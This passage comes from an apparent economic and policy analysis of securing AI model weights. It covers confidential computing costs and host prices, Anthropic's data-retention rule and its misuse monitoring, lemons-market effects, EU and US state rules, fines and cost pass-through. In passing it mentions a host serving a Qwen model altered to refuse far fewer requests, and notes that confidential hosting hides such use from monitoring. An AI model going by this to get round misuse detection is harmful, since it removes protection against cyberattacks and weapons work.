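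### What already rewards security

In the table, the race would disappear if protection saved each developer $2.5 billion instead of $0.6 billion, because each would then protect its weights whatever the other did. Several things could make the private saving that large.

Some companies already guard valuable secrets without a law that forces them to. Aschenbrenner gives the example of quantitative trading firms, where an employee could reveal the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the secrets mostly stay inside. These firms bear nearly the whole loss when a rival copies their methods. The comparison fits an AI developer whose model is stolen by a commercial competitor, but it fits less well if a spy agency steals the model for weapons research and takes none of the developer's customers.

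Concern for reputation also gives a developer only limited reason to spend on security. Brundage thinks a major breach could set a company back badly, but notes that the company may lose neither money nor reputation if the public never learns of the theft. A careful spy agency has good reason to keep its theft secret. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in wartime. This would not affect the developer's profits while peace lasts.

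A developer with a clear lead has a stronger motive, because it could lose that lead if someone stole its weights. The growth of Anthropic's security team suggests that such motives have some effect. Ladish thinks they might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but very probably not SL5. This roughly matches companies' published plans, which AI Lab Watch found mostly stopped at SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful AI. The plans are some evidence that companies spend too little on the highest levels of security, although the companies may also have doubted that SL5 was achievable.

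Cheaper security would narrow the gap without changing anyone's motives. Brundage argues that governments and developers can share the cost of research on confidential computing and secure interfaces, so that each company doesn't have to solve the same problems alone. In the table, cutting the cost of protection from $1 billion to $0.3 billion would make protection worth the money for a developer that lost no business through delay, but not for one that lost $1 billion to a faster rival.

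### Whether better security speeds up the race

One objection to more security is that it may lead governments and companies to race harder and take less care. If a rival state can steal the winner's weights, coming first in AI brings only a short lead, and coming second is not a disaster. Secure weights increase both the benefit of winning and the harm of losing.

Aschenbrenner expects the opposite, because a country with a lead of a year or two has time to make its systems safe but would have to rush if its weights were stolen. AI Lab Watch likewise argues that a developer cannot give safety much priority if others can immediately take whatever it builds. Both effects are plausible, though nobody has measured either. The prospect of a secure lead may encourage a race beforehand, while having one makes it easier to slow down afterwards.

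The objection is mainly about rivalry between states over the most powerful systems. It hardly applies to thefts by criminals, who would use the weights for fraud or hacking and are not competing to build the next model.

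## Whether customers pay for confidentiality

Customers could give developers a reason to protect weights by paying more for models that are hard to steal, but they have little motive to. If a spy agency copies Claude's weights, a bank that uses Claude still gets the same answers at the same price the next day. The theft harms the bank only indirectly, for example if criminals use the stolen model to attack it, whereas a leak of the bank's own prompts would harm it directly.

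The services that confidential hosts sell fit this pattern. Tinfoil, whose founders ran some of the speed tests described earlier, serves models on confidential hardware. Tinfoil's *Chat models* lists six models, each with a link to a public copy of its weights, so customers who use them are buying confidentiality only for their data. According to Tinfoil's *Verifiably Private AI*, the company also protects secret weights, but it sells that service to the businesses that own the weights.

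### When one purchase protects both

Confidential hardware can protect prompts and weights together. A press release on Zawya, a business news site, advertises Phala's service as covering prompts, outputs and weights at once. Whether a customer's payment also makes secret weights safer depends on what the customer buys:

| Purchase | Who loses access to the data | Who loses access to the weights |
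|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a confidential host | Host and cloud company | Nobody, because the weights are public |
| Secret model on rented servers in confidential mode | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Secret model on confidential servers that also lock out the developer's staff | Cloud company and developer | Cloud company, and the developer's staff on those servers |
| Secret model on the customer's own confidential servers | Developer | Customer |
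| Storage of chat logs in the customer's own cloud account | Developer's staff | Nobody |

The two interests overlap most when a customer has a model trained on its own records. The weights may then contain some of the customer's secrets, which a thief may be able to extract.

Even when the same hardware protects customer data and model weights, a developer can sell data confidentiality to one customer at a time, but a thief needs only one unprotected copy of the weights. For example, a developer might have revenue of $33 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in early 2026. If the customers who bring in a tenth of that would pay 5% more for data confidentiality, the premium would be about $160 million. Running every server in confidential mode would cost about $150 million at a 3% throughput loss, so the premium would cover it. But the developer could collect the same premium by protecting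 only the servers those customers use, for about $15 million. No customer would be paying the other $135 million needed to protect the weights on the remaining servers.

Splitting customers between confidential and ordinary servers raises costs because each batch of requests is smaller. If confidential mode adds only a few per cent to costs, a developer might find it simpler to use it everywhere. Privacy-minded customers would then pay for some weight protection without asking for it.

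### The same model at ordinary and confidential hosts

Open-weight models offer a way to look for a price premium, because ordinary and confidential hosts sell the same ones. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* and *MoonshotAI: Kimi K3* give prices from about 20 hosts each in late November 2026. The first is a fairly small model that OpenAI published in 2025, and the second is a much larger one that the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026. Phala's *OpenAI: GPT OSS 120B* and Chutes' *Pricing* provide prices from confidential hosts. In this table, each pair is the price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens:

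| Seller | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest listing on OpenRouter | $0.03 / $0.15 | $0.28 / $9.60 |
| Most common price on OpenRouter | $0.15 / $0.60 | $3.00 / $15.00 |
| Phala (confidential) | $0.15 / $0.60 | $3.00 / $15.00 |
| Chutes (confidential) | – | $1.85 / $9.50 |

Phala charges the most common price for both models. Chutes, which says it runs all its featured models on confidential hardware without a markup, has the lowest output price of any host for Kimi K3. For the agent token mix used earlier, which is 90% cached input, a million Kimi K3 tokens cost 81 cents at Phala, 50 cents at Chutes and 33 cents at the cheapest listing.

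Prices for Kimi K2.6, an older model, show no pattern either. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* compares 22 hosts on a monthly workload of 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. In June 2026, Moonshot itself charged $263 for this workload. Chutes charged $216, close to the cheapest host's $204, while Phala was the second most expensive at $302. By November, Chutes's price for the workload had fallen to about $113, but Phala's had not changed.

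Tinfoil has sometimes been more expensive. Its introductory post, *Launch HN*, offered its API at a flat $2 per million tokens. Phala's *MoonshotAI: Kimi K2 Thinking* lists Tinfoil at $2 for both input and output, with no discount for cached input. For the agent mix, this flat price is about two and a half times Phala's price for the newer Kimi K3, though it is cheap for a customer who mostly buys output.

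### Why the price gaps say little about confidentiality

A host's price depends on much more than whether it uses confidential mode. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* measured a computing cost of 1.1 cents per million tokens on a B200, with eight input tokens for every output token. For the same mix, hosts on OpenRouter charge between 4.3 and 39 cents, most commonly 20 cents. Even a 25% throughput loss from confidential mode would add less than 0.4 cents to the computing cost. The differences between hosts are so much larger that a modest charge for confidentiality would be impossible to pick out.

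Prices also don't measure the most a customer would pay. One customer whose testimonial Tinfoil publishes could not send private code to the big AI companies and would otherwise have had to buy and maintain expensive hardware. A company in that position would probably pay far more than Tinfoil charges. Another customer, who had bad experiences with other hosts, says Tinfoil lets users check which model is running. That benefit is separate from confidentiality but comes with the same purchase.

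Phala's discounts suggest that confidentiality gives it little power to raise prices on an open marketplace. OpenRouter's *Phala* page lists six of the company's 20 models at discounts of 15–40%, including Kimi K3 at 15%. But Phala may be offering the discounts to attract new customers, as any young company might.

GPU rents would avoid some of these problems, since a customer who rents a GPU chooses the software and the model. Chutes rents out a confidential RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, for $2.25 an hour plus a one-time fee of $6.75, but its price list has no ordinary version of that GPU for comparison. Comparing rents would also understate the price of confidentiality, because the renter bears the throughput loss. If confidential mode cuts throughput by 8%, a renter who pays $2.25 gets only as many tokens as $2.07 would buy on an ordinary GPU at the same hourly rent.

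### What customers choose

Purchase records are better evidence than price lists, and on OpenRouter few customers choose confidential hosts. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that Phala handled 69.6 billion tokens on 26 August 2026 and Chutes 9.6 billion. Together they accounted for about 0.4% of both the tokens it recorded and the estimated revenue. On 27 November, neither was in Vantage's top 15 by tokens or revenue.

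Kimi K3 allows a narrower comparison, because every host runs the same model. The listing whose price matches Chutes' had 0.3% of Kimi K3's tokens, and the one whose price nearly matches Phala's had 0.9%. Hosts that charged less than 50 cents for input had 59%. But customers may have avoided the listing that appears to be Chutes because it was the slowest, with a typical wait of ten seconds.

Customers on the same marketplace do pay extra for speed. The fastest host of gpt-oss-120b generates 822 tokens a second and charges about nine times as much as the cheapest. It still handles 10.6% of the model's tokens.

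However, OpenRouter decrypts each request before passing it on, so customers who want nobody else to read their prompts have good reason to go directly to Phala or Tinfoil. The 0.4% is therefore better evidence about developers who compare providers than about banks and hospitals.

Some companies choose hosts for their confidentiality. DuckDuckGo, whose Duck.ai service offers chatbots from several suppliers, already requires every supplier to promise not to keep data. It told Tinfoil that hardware attestation also lets it enforce that policy. Tinfoil selected this and the other testimonials, so they show that such buyers exist but not how many there are. One testimonial also describes switching to frontier models when necessary, which suggests that buyers sometimes put performance ahead of privacy.

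### Anthropic's data-retention rule

Larger businesses made a more revealing choice after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. With that launch, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its best models for at least 30 days. It explained that customers with zero-retention agreements could keep those terms for older Claude models but not for the new ones. These customers had to choose between better performance and more privacy.

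Many customers chose privacy. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* reports that Microsoft, which resells Claude, told its own employees the next day not to use Fable 5 for work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions. Ramp attributed Fable 5's small share of business tokens in its first month to its price, but the retention rule must also have deterred some customers.

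To reassure customers about their data, Anthropic said it recorded all access in a log that reviewers could not alter and offered eligible customers control over the encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why many still objected. A company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify its own customers and revise its contracts. Strict rules may also govern who can read legal files or drug safety reports. The objections therefore reflect legal duties as well as a preference for privacy.

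In September, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. It consulted more than 100 businesses on the design, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention, so customers who disliked Anthropic's rule had an alternative. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reports that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

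Anthropic does not charge for the system and did not raise its API prices, though customers pay their cloud companies for storage. The privacy therefore carries no listed premium, but Anthropic gained business from customers who might otherwise have stayed away.

The lost business was serious enough for Anthropic to discuss the retention problem in its prospectus. Mowshowitz lists the problem, along with the dip in model quality, as a reason for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. Nobody has published an estimate of the loss, but even one percentage point of growth that quarter was worth about $116 million in revenue, more than the $74 million that confidential mode would have cost for the whole first half of the year at a 3% throughput loss.

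Customers can therefore reward a developer substantially without paying a higher price per token. That reward is part of *R* in the earlier formula, the amount a measure earns from customers. But customers rewarded Anthropic for changing where it stores their logs, which does not protect Claude's weights.

### Privacy and the detection of misuse

Anthropic introduced the rule to catch people who misuse its models, not to collect training data. The most sophisticated of these people spread an attack over many sessions and accounts, so each request may look harmless on its own. To see the pattern, Anthropic has to store requests and compare them over time. Stolen customer passwords are also hard to spot without a record of normal use.

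The September system is meant to detect serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, without Anthropic holding the data. Anthropic's software scans recent activity and sends any warning directly to the customer. The customer's staff then investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

Warning the customer works well when an outsider has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to know. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, or if the employee who receives the warning is involved. Anthropic limits this risk by deciding which customers are eligible. It could not safely offer the same terms to anonymous buyers.

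Confidential hosts of open-weight models offer more privacy. Tinfoil's protected servers keep no data between requests, so the company cannot connect suspicious activity across sessions. Phala uses confidential hardware to serve a version of Qwen3.8 altered to refuse far fewer requests. A host that cannot see prompts is unlikely to notice what people do with such a model.

A developer could run a monitoring program inside the protected hardware and let only its warnings out. Customers could check through attestation that the program sends nothing else. But the program would still need stored data to detect patterns over several weeks, and data from all the companies involved to detect an attack spread over many of them.

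Monitoring also protects some of the value of secret weights. A competitor can imitate a model without stealing its weights, by training another model on millions of its answers. A promise of privacy to customers can make this copying harder to detect by preventing the developer from examining its traffic.

### Private clouds that come with a phone

Apple and Google provide data confidentiality without selling it as a separate product. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The device sends a request only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has published for outside inspection. The servers delete the data after answering, and Apple's staff cannot read it. Tinfoil describes its service as similar but available on more kinds of device.

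Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on isolated cloud hardware for some Pixel phone features, and Google promises that even Google cannot see the data.

Neither company charges users separately for these protections, so each covers the cost through phone sales or its other business. Both evidently expect privacy to help them compete, but an iPhone buyer also pays for the camera, the screen and the brand, so sales figures don't show how much the private cloud is worth to that buyer.

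Google's service also puts secret weights on isolated hardware. That may protect them on those servers, but Google serves Gemini in many other ways, so a thief could look for a copy elsewhere.

### Buyers cannot see how safe the weights are

Even customers who would pay for better security have trouble telling which companies provide it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes this problem in the used-car market. If buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

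The same can happen with confidentiality. Suppose real protection is worth 10 cents per million tokens to a customer and costs the seller 3 cents, while a false promise costs nothing. If half the sellers who promise protection are honest, a customer who can't tell them apart will pay up to 5 cents extra. An honest seller keeps 2 cents of that and a dishonest one keeps all 5. That higher profit attracts more dishonest sellers, which lowers what customers will pay. Once fewer than 30% of sellers are honest, customers will pay less than 3 cents, so honest sellers lose money on protection and stop offering it, even though customers value it at more than three times its cost.

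Attestation solves much of this problem for data confidentiality. Tinfoil publishes its software, and before sending any data, the customer's program automatically checks that the server is running that software. The customer doesn't have to rely on the host's promise, but still has to trust the chipmakers and whoever has inspected the published code.

The same check helps far less with weight confidentiality. It covers only the server that handles the customer's request, but the developer may have thousands of other servers, along with backups, research machines and employees who can access them. A thief could steal another copy of the weights even if the one on the server the customer checked is well protected. Developers may also be reluctant to publish the software that runs their best models, in which case customers need a trusted outsider to inspect it.

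Auditors can check things that attestation cannot cover, such as staff vetting, locks and the handling of backups. Tinfoil says it complies with SOC 2, a widely used standard under which an outside accountant reports on a company's security controls. Such reports help customers avoid careless suppliers, but they do not measure whether a company could withstand a foreign intelligence service. A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and it has good reason to keep details of its defences out of any report that thieves might read.

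A certificate that states a specific security level would help customers compare developers, but it would earn a developer little from customers who don't care how secure the weights are. In the numerical example, customers valued protection at 10 cents and needed only to know who provided it. But a bank that places no value on the safety of Claude's weights won't pay extra for it, even with perfect information. Certificates would matter more to buyers that bear some of the wider harm from theft, such as a defence ministry whose enemies might use the stolen model against it.

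## What regulators and public buyers require now

Governments can reward weight security where customers don't, either by fining developers that neglect it or by buying only from those that take care. Three laws now deal with the security of weights:

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
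| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What they must protect | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights |
| Against whom | Attackers the developer names, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders | Internal or external parties | Internal or external parties |
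| Level of security | "Adequate" | Whatever the developer's own plan promises | Whatever the developer's own plan promises |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | The Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### What counts as adequate in Europe

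The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. As enacted in 2024, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 55* requires providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists model theft among the dangers and weights among the things to secure. Neither passage specifies how much protection is adequate.

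The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the Code may also shape what governments elsewhere expect.

A developer that signs the Code sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. The developer then adopts the security measures listed in the Code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. It reports its goal and measures to the AI Office, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's 2024 study.

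Every goal must cover roughly the same attackers as SL3. The Code's list of these attackers does not include foreign intelligence services, so a developer has to prepare for them only if it expects them to attack or if the AI Office successfully argues that it should.

Most of the listed measures cost little per token. A developer must keep a register of every device holding a copy of the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and check the background of anyone who could access them. It must also test its defences by attacking them, as often as the risks warrant.

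The Code also lists confidential computing, but only "as appropriate". A developer that would lose 25% of its throughput to confidential computing could reasonably argue that it isn't appropriate. That argument is much weaker if the loss is 3%, so serving software that reduces the loss makes this part of the Code harder to avoid.

### The exemption for models that open-weight rivals have overtaken

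The Code exempts a model from its whole security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a developer has three closed-weight models that score 90, 75 and 60 on some agreed measure of capability, and the best open-weight model scores 70. The developer has to protect only the first two. If another company then releases the weights of a model that scores 80, the developer no longer has to protect the model that scores 75.

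If open-weight models stay less than a year behind flagship models, the commitment will cover each new flagship for less than a year after its release. A developer that stopped improving its models would soon have none that the commitment required it to protect. A developer can also end its duty to protect a model by publishing the weights, which may exempt its rivals' weaker models too.

The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a secret model if a better one is free. It also lifts the duty first from cheap models, where price pressure is greatest, while a flagship that no open-weight model matches stays covered. This weakens the argument that falling token prices threaten security funding, because developers don't have to fund this protection from the models with the thinnest margins.

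The exemption's weak point is that the Code does not specify how to decide whether one model is less capable than another. A model with secret weights could be less capable overall than an open-weight one but better at hacking, and the exemption doesn't say which matters. Under a stricter rule elsewhere in the Code, a developer can treat a new model as no riskier than an older one only after showing that it scores no higher, apart from minor differences, on tests of both general capability and the specific risk. A similar requirement would make the exemption harder to abuse.

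A theft can also do harm that a free download doesn't, because stolen weights may reveal an unpublished architecture, which could help a competitor even if the model is out of date. The exemption applies only to the Code, not to the duty of adequate protection in Article 55, and by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### A strong regulator with a small staff

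The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) describes them article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to make changes and impose fines. Companies that build on a model can complain about its cybersecurity, and people who work with its developer can report violations confidentially. The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

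The AI Office also sees security plans that developers don't publish. A developer that has signed the Code must give the Office its report by the time a model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim version. It can redact the report only if national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report at least every six months. The Office can therefore compare developers and challenge one that has set itself an easy goal.

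It probably has too few people to do so. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Mills, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026), reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, asking about security, safety and copyright. That is about one member of the unit per company. Mills dates the requests to 1 September, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.

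Officials have since taken a harder line. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These cases concern what AI agents did, so they are only indirect evidence of how strictly the AI Office will treat poorly guarded weights.

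### California and New York ask for a plan

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law doesn't define "unreleased", but it uses "deploy" for offering a model to customers, so "unreleased model weights" most naturally includes the secret weights of a model already on sale.

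California's law sets no minimum level of security. Suppose one developer promises in its plan to use confidential computing on every server, at $150 million a year, and a rival promises only encryption and background checks, at $10 million a year. Both plans would comply. If the first developer then left some servers unprotected, the state could fine it for breaking its own plan, although its weights might still be safer than the rival's, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. A developer can also weaken its plan later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

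The law also does not require developers to report every theft. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, or to harm from one of the catastrophic risks the law defines. If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report it. Employees who handle catastrophic risks can tell the authorities if the company breaks its plan, and the law protects them from retaliation.

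SB 53 makes security claims more credible because a developer can be liable for materially misleading statements about whether it follows its published plan. This helps honest developers a little, since buyers can't inspect security themselves. But developers can redact details to protect their cybersecurity, so buyers may see only part of the plan.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's clause on weights almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New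 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

New York still goes further than California in some ways. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write rules to implement it. Developers fund the office through fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department could demand fuller reports, but a rule setting a minimum level of security might go beyond the law, which mainly requires developers to describe and follow their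 own plans.

Neither state law adds much to the leading developers' costs. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this approach too weak for a national law and wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. Mitch and colleagues describe the opposite risk, that strict security rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out. The two states avoid keeping small firms out by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from having to publish a plan, but an exempt developer could still own a model worth stealing.

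### Federal bills and export controls

Congress could replace both state laws. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and two drafts from 2026 would override state rules. The House draft, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would do so for three years, but one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A separate bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

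Export controls came closer to setting a minimum security standard. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted exports of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set security conditions for storing them abroad. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Such controls mainly govern where a developer may send its weights, so they would have done less to protect copies kept in the United States.

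### Comparing the fines with the cost of security

Fines count towards *R* in the earlier formula. In the example that went with it, they would have to add $50 million to make the security measure worth its cost to the developer:

| Rule | Largest fine | What would make up $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Anthropic in 2027 | At least $1 billion | Lowering the chance of the largest fine by 5 percentage points |
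| EU, OpenAI in 2026 | About $390 million | Lowering that chance by 13 percentage points |
| California | $1 million per violation | Avoiding 50 fines |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Avoiding 18 fines |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | Avoiding 200 days of fines for one violation |

The EU figures follow from the European Commission's *Article 101*, which bases the limit on worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $33.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and OpenAI's was $13.07 billion in 2025.

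The EU's fines are large enough to change a developer's decision about a single measure, but they are less likely to close the whole gap between private and social spending. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the developer would have to spend another $423 million a year to close the gap, and this would lower its own expected losses by only about $166 million. To justify the remaining $257 million, the extra spending would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion fine by about 26 percentage points. A first offence is also unlikely to bring the largest fine, since the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

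The EU can fine a developer for negligence even if nobody has stolen its weights, whereas a theft damages the developer's reputation only if the public learns of it. A withdrawal from the EU market could cost more than any fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, losing those sales for three months would cost $3.4 billion at the third quarter's rate.

Falling token prices can weaken the threat of a European fine. If prices halve and a large developer sells no more tokens, its turnover halves and so does the maximum fine, while guards and security engineers cost the same. The maximum is the higher of €15 million and a share of turnover, so it stops falling once turnover drops below €500 million.

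### Governments as customers

Governments have more reason than banks to care about stolen weights, but their purchasing rules focus on protecting their own data. In the United States, cloud services that handle federal data generally need authorisation under FedRAMP, a government-wide security programme. A provider documents its security controls, has an independent assessor test them and accepts continued monitoring. The requirements get stricter the more damage a breach of that data could do. The Defense Department adds stricter security levels for military data.

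These controls can also protect the copies of a model that run on the government's servers, but they don't require the developer to protect its other copies in the same way. Mitch and colleagues propose extending FedRAMP to the security of AI developers themselves, which suggests that the programme doesn't already cover it.

Defence contracts are valuable but small compared with the leading developers' other sales. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded four developers, including OpenAI and Google, contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full amount would equal 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and, at the company's 33% gross margin, would leave about $66 million after serving costs.

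Running the government's share of the work in confidential mode would cost OpenAI only about $4 million at a 3% throughput loss. Doing the same for all its customers would have cost about $260 million in 2025, if all its serving ran on NVIDIA GPUs. Revenue from the contract would easily pay for protected servers for the government, but not for protecting every copy of the weights. A government could require the wider protection as a condition of sale, but OpenAI could afford to decline because 98.5% of its revenue comes from elsewhere. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements may deter developers from taking part.

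## How security duties could bind all competitors equally

A developer can decline a government contract, whereas a security law is mandatory. How much the law costs a developer depends partly on whether its rivals must obey it too, because raising prices is less risky when they face the same cost.

### How much of the cost reaches customers

Economists often study this question with the Cournot model, in which a few firms sell the same product and each decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. Suppose the price falls in a straight line as sales grow, so that *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total number of tokens sold. Firm *i* sells *q*ᵢ tokens at a cost of *c*ᵢ each. One more sale brings in *P* but lowers the price of all its other tokens by *b*, so the firm expands until:

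*P* − *bq*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ

Adding up this equation for all *n* firms gives *nP* − *bQ* = the sum of their unit costs. Since *bQ* equals *a* − *P*, the price is:

*P* = (*a* + sum of all unit costs) ÷ (*n* + 1)

If a security rule adds *t* to the unit cost of *k* firms, the sum rises by *kt*, and therefore:

price rise = *kt* ÷ (*n* + 1)

RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a study for Britain's competition authority, derives how much a cost raises prices depending on how many competitors bear it. With four firms, the price rises by 20% of the cost if only one firm bears it, 60% if three do, and 80% if all four do.

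Suppose four developers each spend $4 on computing per million tokens and the market price is $8. A rule then adds 50 cents to the cost of those it binds:

| Developers bound | Price rise | Pass-through | Profit of each bound developer | Profit of each unbound developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 cents | 20% | −19% | +5% |
| Three | 30 cents | 60% | −10% | +16% |
| Four | 40 cents | 80% | −5% | – |

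The fourth firm, which the security duties don't bind, could be a foreign developer the law doesn't cover or a company that hosts open-weight models and has no secret weights to guard. When the duties bind the other three firms, the fourth firm's share of tokens sold rises from 25% to 27%.

Critics of security rules worry about this shift of customers. Its effect on security depends on where the customers go. If they move to an open-weight host, developers bound by the rules lose money, but nobody's secret weights become easier to steal. If they move to a foreign developer with a powerful secret model and weak defences, the rules have made poorly guarded weights more profitable.

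The model assumes identical products, a constant cost per token, straight-line demand and no new competitors, but AI products differ. Zimmerman and Carlson (2010), in *Competition and cost pass-through in differentiated oligopolies*, found that when products differ, the share of its own cost that a single firm can pass on falls at first as competitors are added, then rises back towards 50%. A developer with a distinctive flagship model might therefore recover more than 20% on its own. The developer of a cheap model with many open-weight substitutes may be unable to pass on anything because of the prices hosts charge for those substitutes. RBB Economics' review of real markets found some evidence that firms pass on shared costs more fully than their own, but no clear evidence on the size of the difference.

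For confidential computing, the share of the cost that developers pass on to customers has little effect on prices. At a 3% throughput loss, a developer that spends 15% of its revenue on serving would need to raise its price by about 0.5% to cover the cost. Passing on 80% of that cost rather than 20% would add about 0.3% to the price.

The cost of guards, vetting and security engineers is mostly fixed. In this model, a fixed cost does not change the price, even if every firm bears it, unless it drives a firm out of the market. Binding everyone would still help with delay, because if security holds up every developer by a month, none of them loses customers to a faster rival. Slower work may be the largest burden of protecting weights, so this is probably a better reason for equal duties than pass-through.

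### RAND's four approaches

To see how such duties might work, Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records, card payments and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. They then outlined four approaches for AI and rated each of them:

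| Approach | Who has to comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

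The ratings are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to tell which existing regimes produce the best security, and few of their interviewees worked at AI companies. The ratings are also not entirely consistent, since a longer comparison in the same study lists the burden of industry certification as moderate.

Under the government-enforced approach, Congress would give a new institute in the Commerce Department power over developers. A developer's duties would grow with the computing used to train its model. Above 10^26 operations, it would need a plan for stopping state attackers, and government hackers would test its defences. The illustrative fines for the worst violations start at $10 million plus $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. In the earlier example, a developer needed another $50 million of benefit before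 it would buy a security measure. Avoiding eight days of these fines would provide that benefit.

Federal authorisation would work much like FedRAMP and would apply only to developers that want to sell to the government. Certification would depend on a consortium of developers that writes standards, accredits auditors and publishes the results. Joining would be optional, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. If only one of four developers joined, it could lose a fifth of its profit, like the single bound firm in the table above. Developers would therefore be reluctant to join unless they expected the others to.

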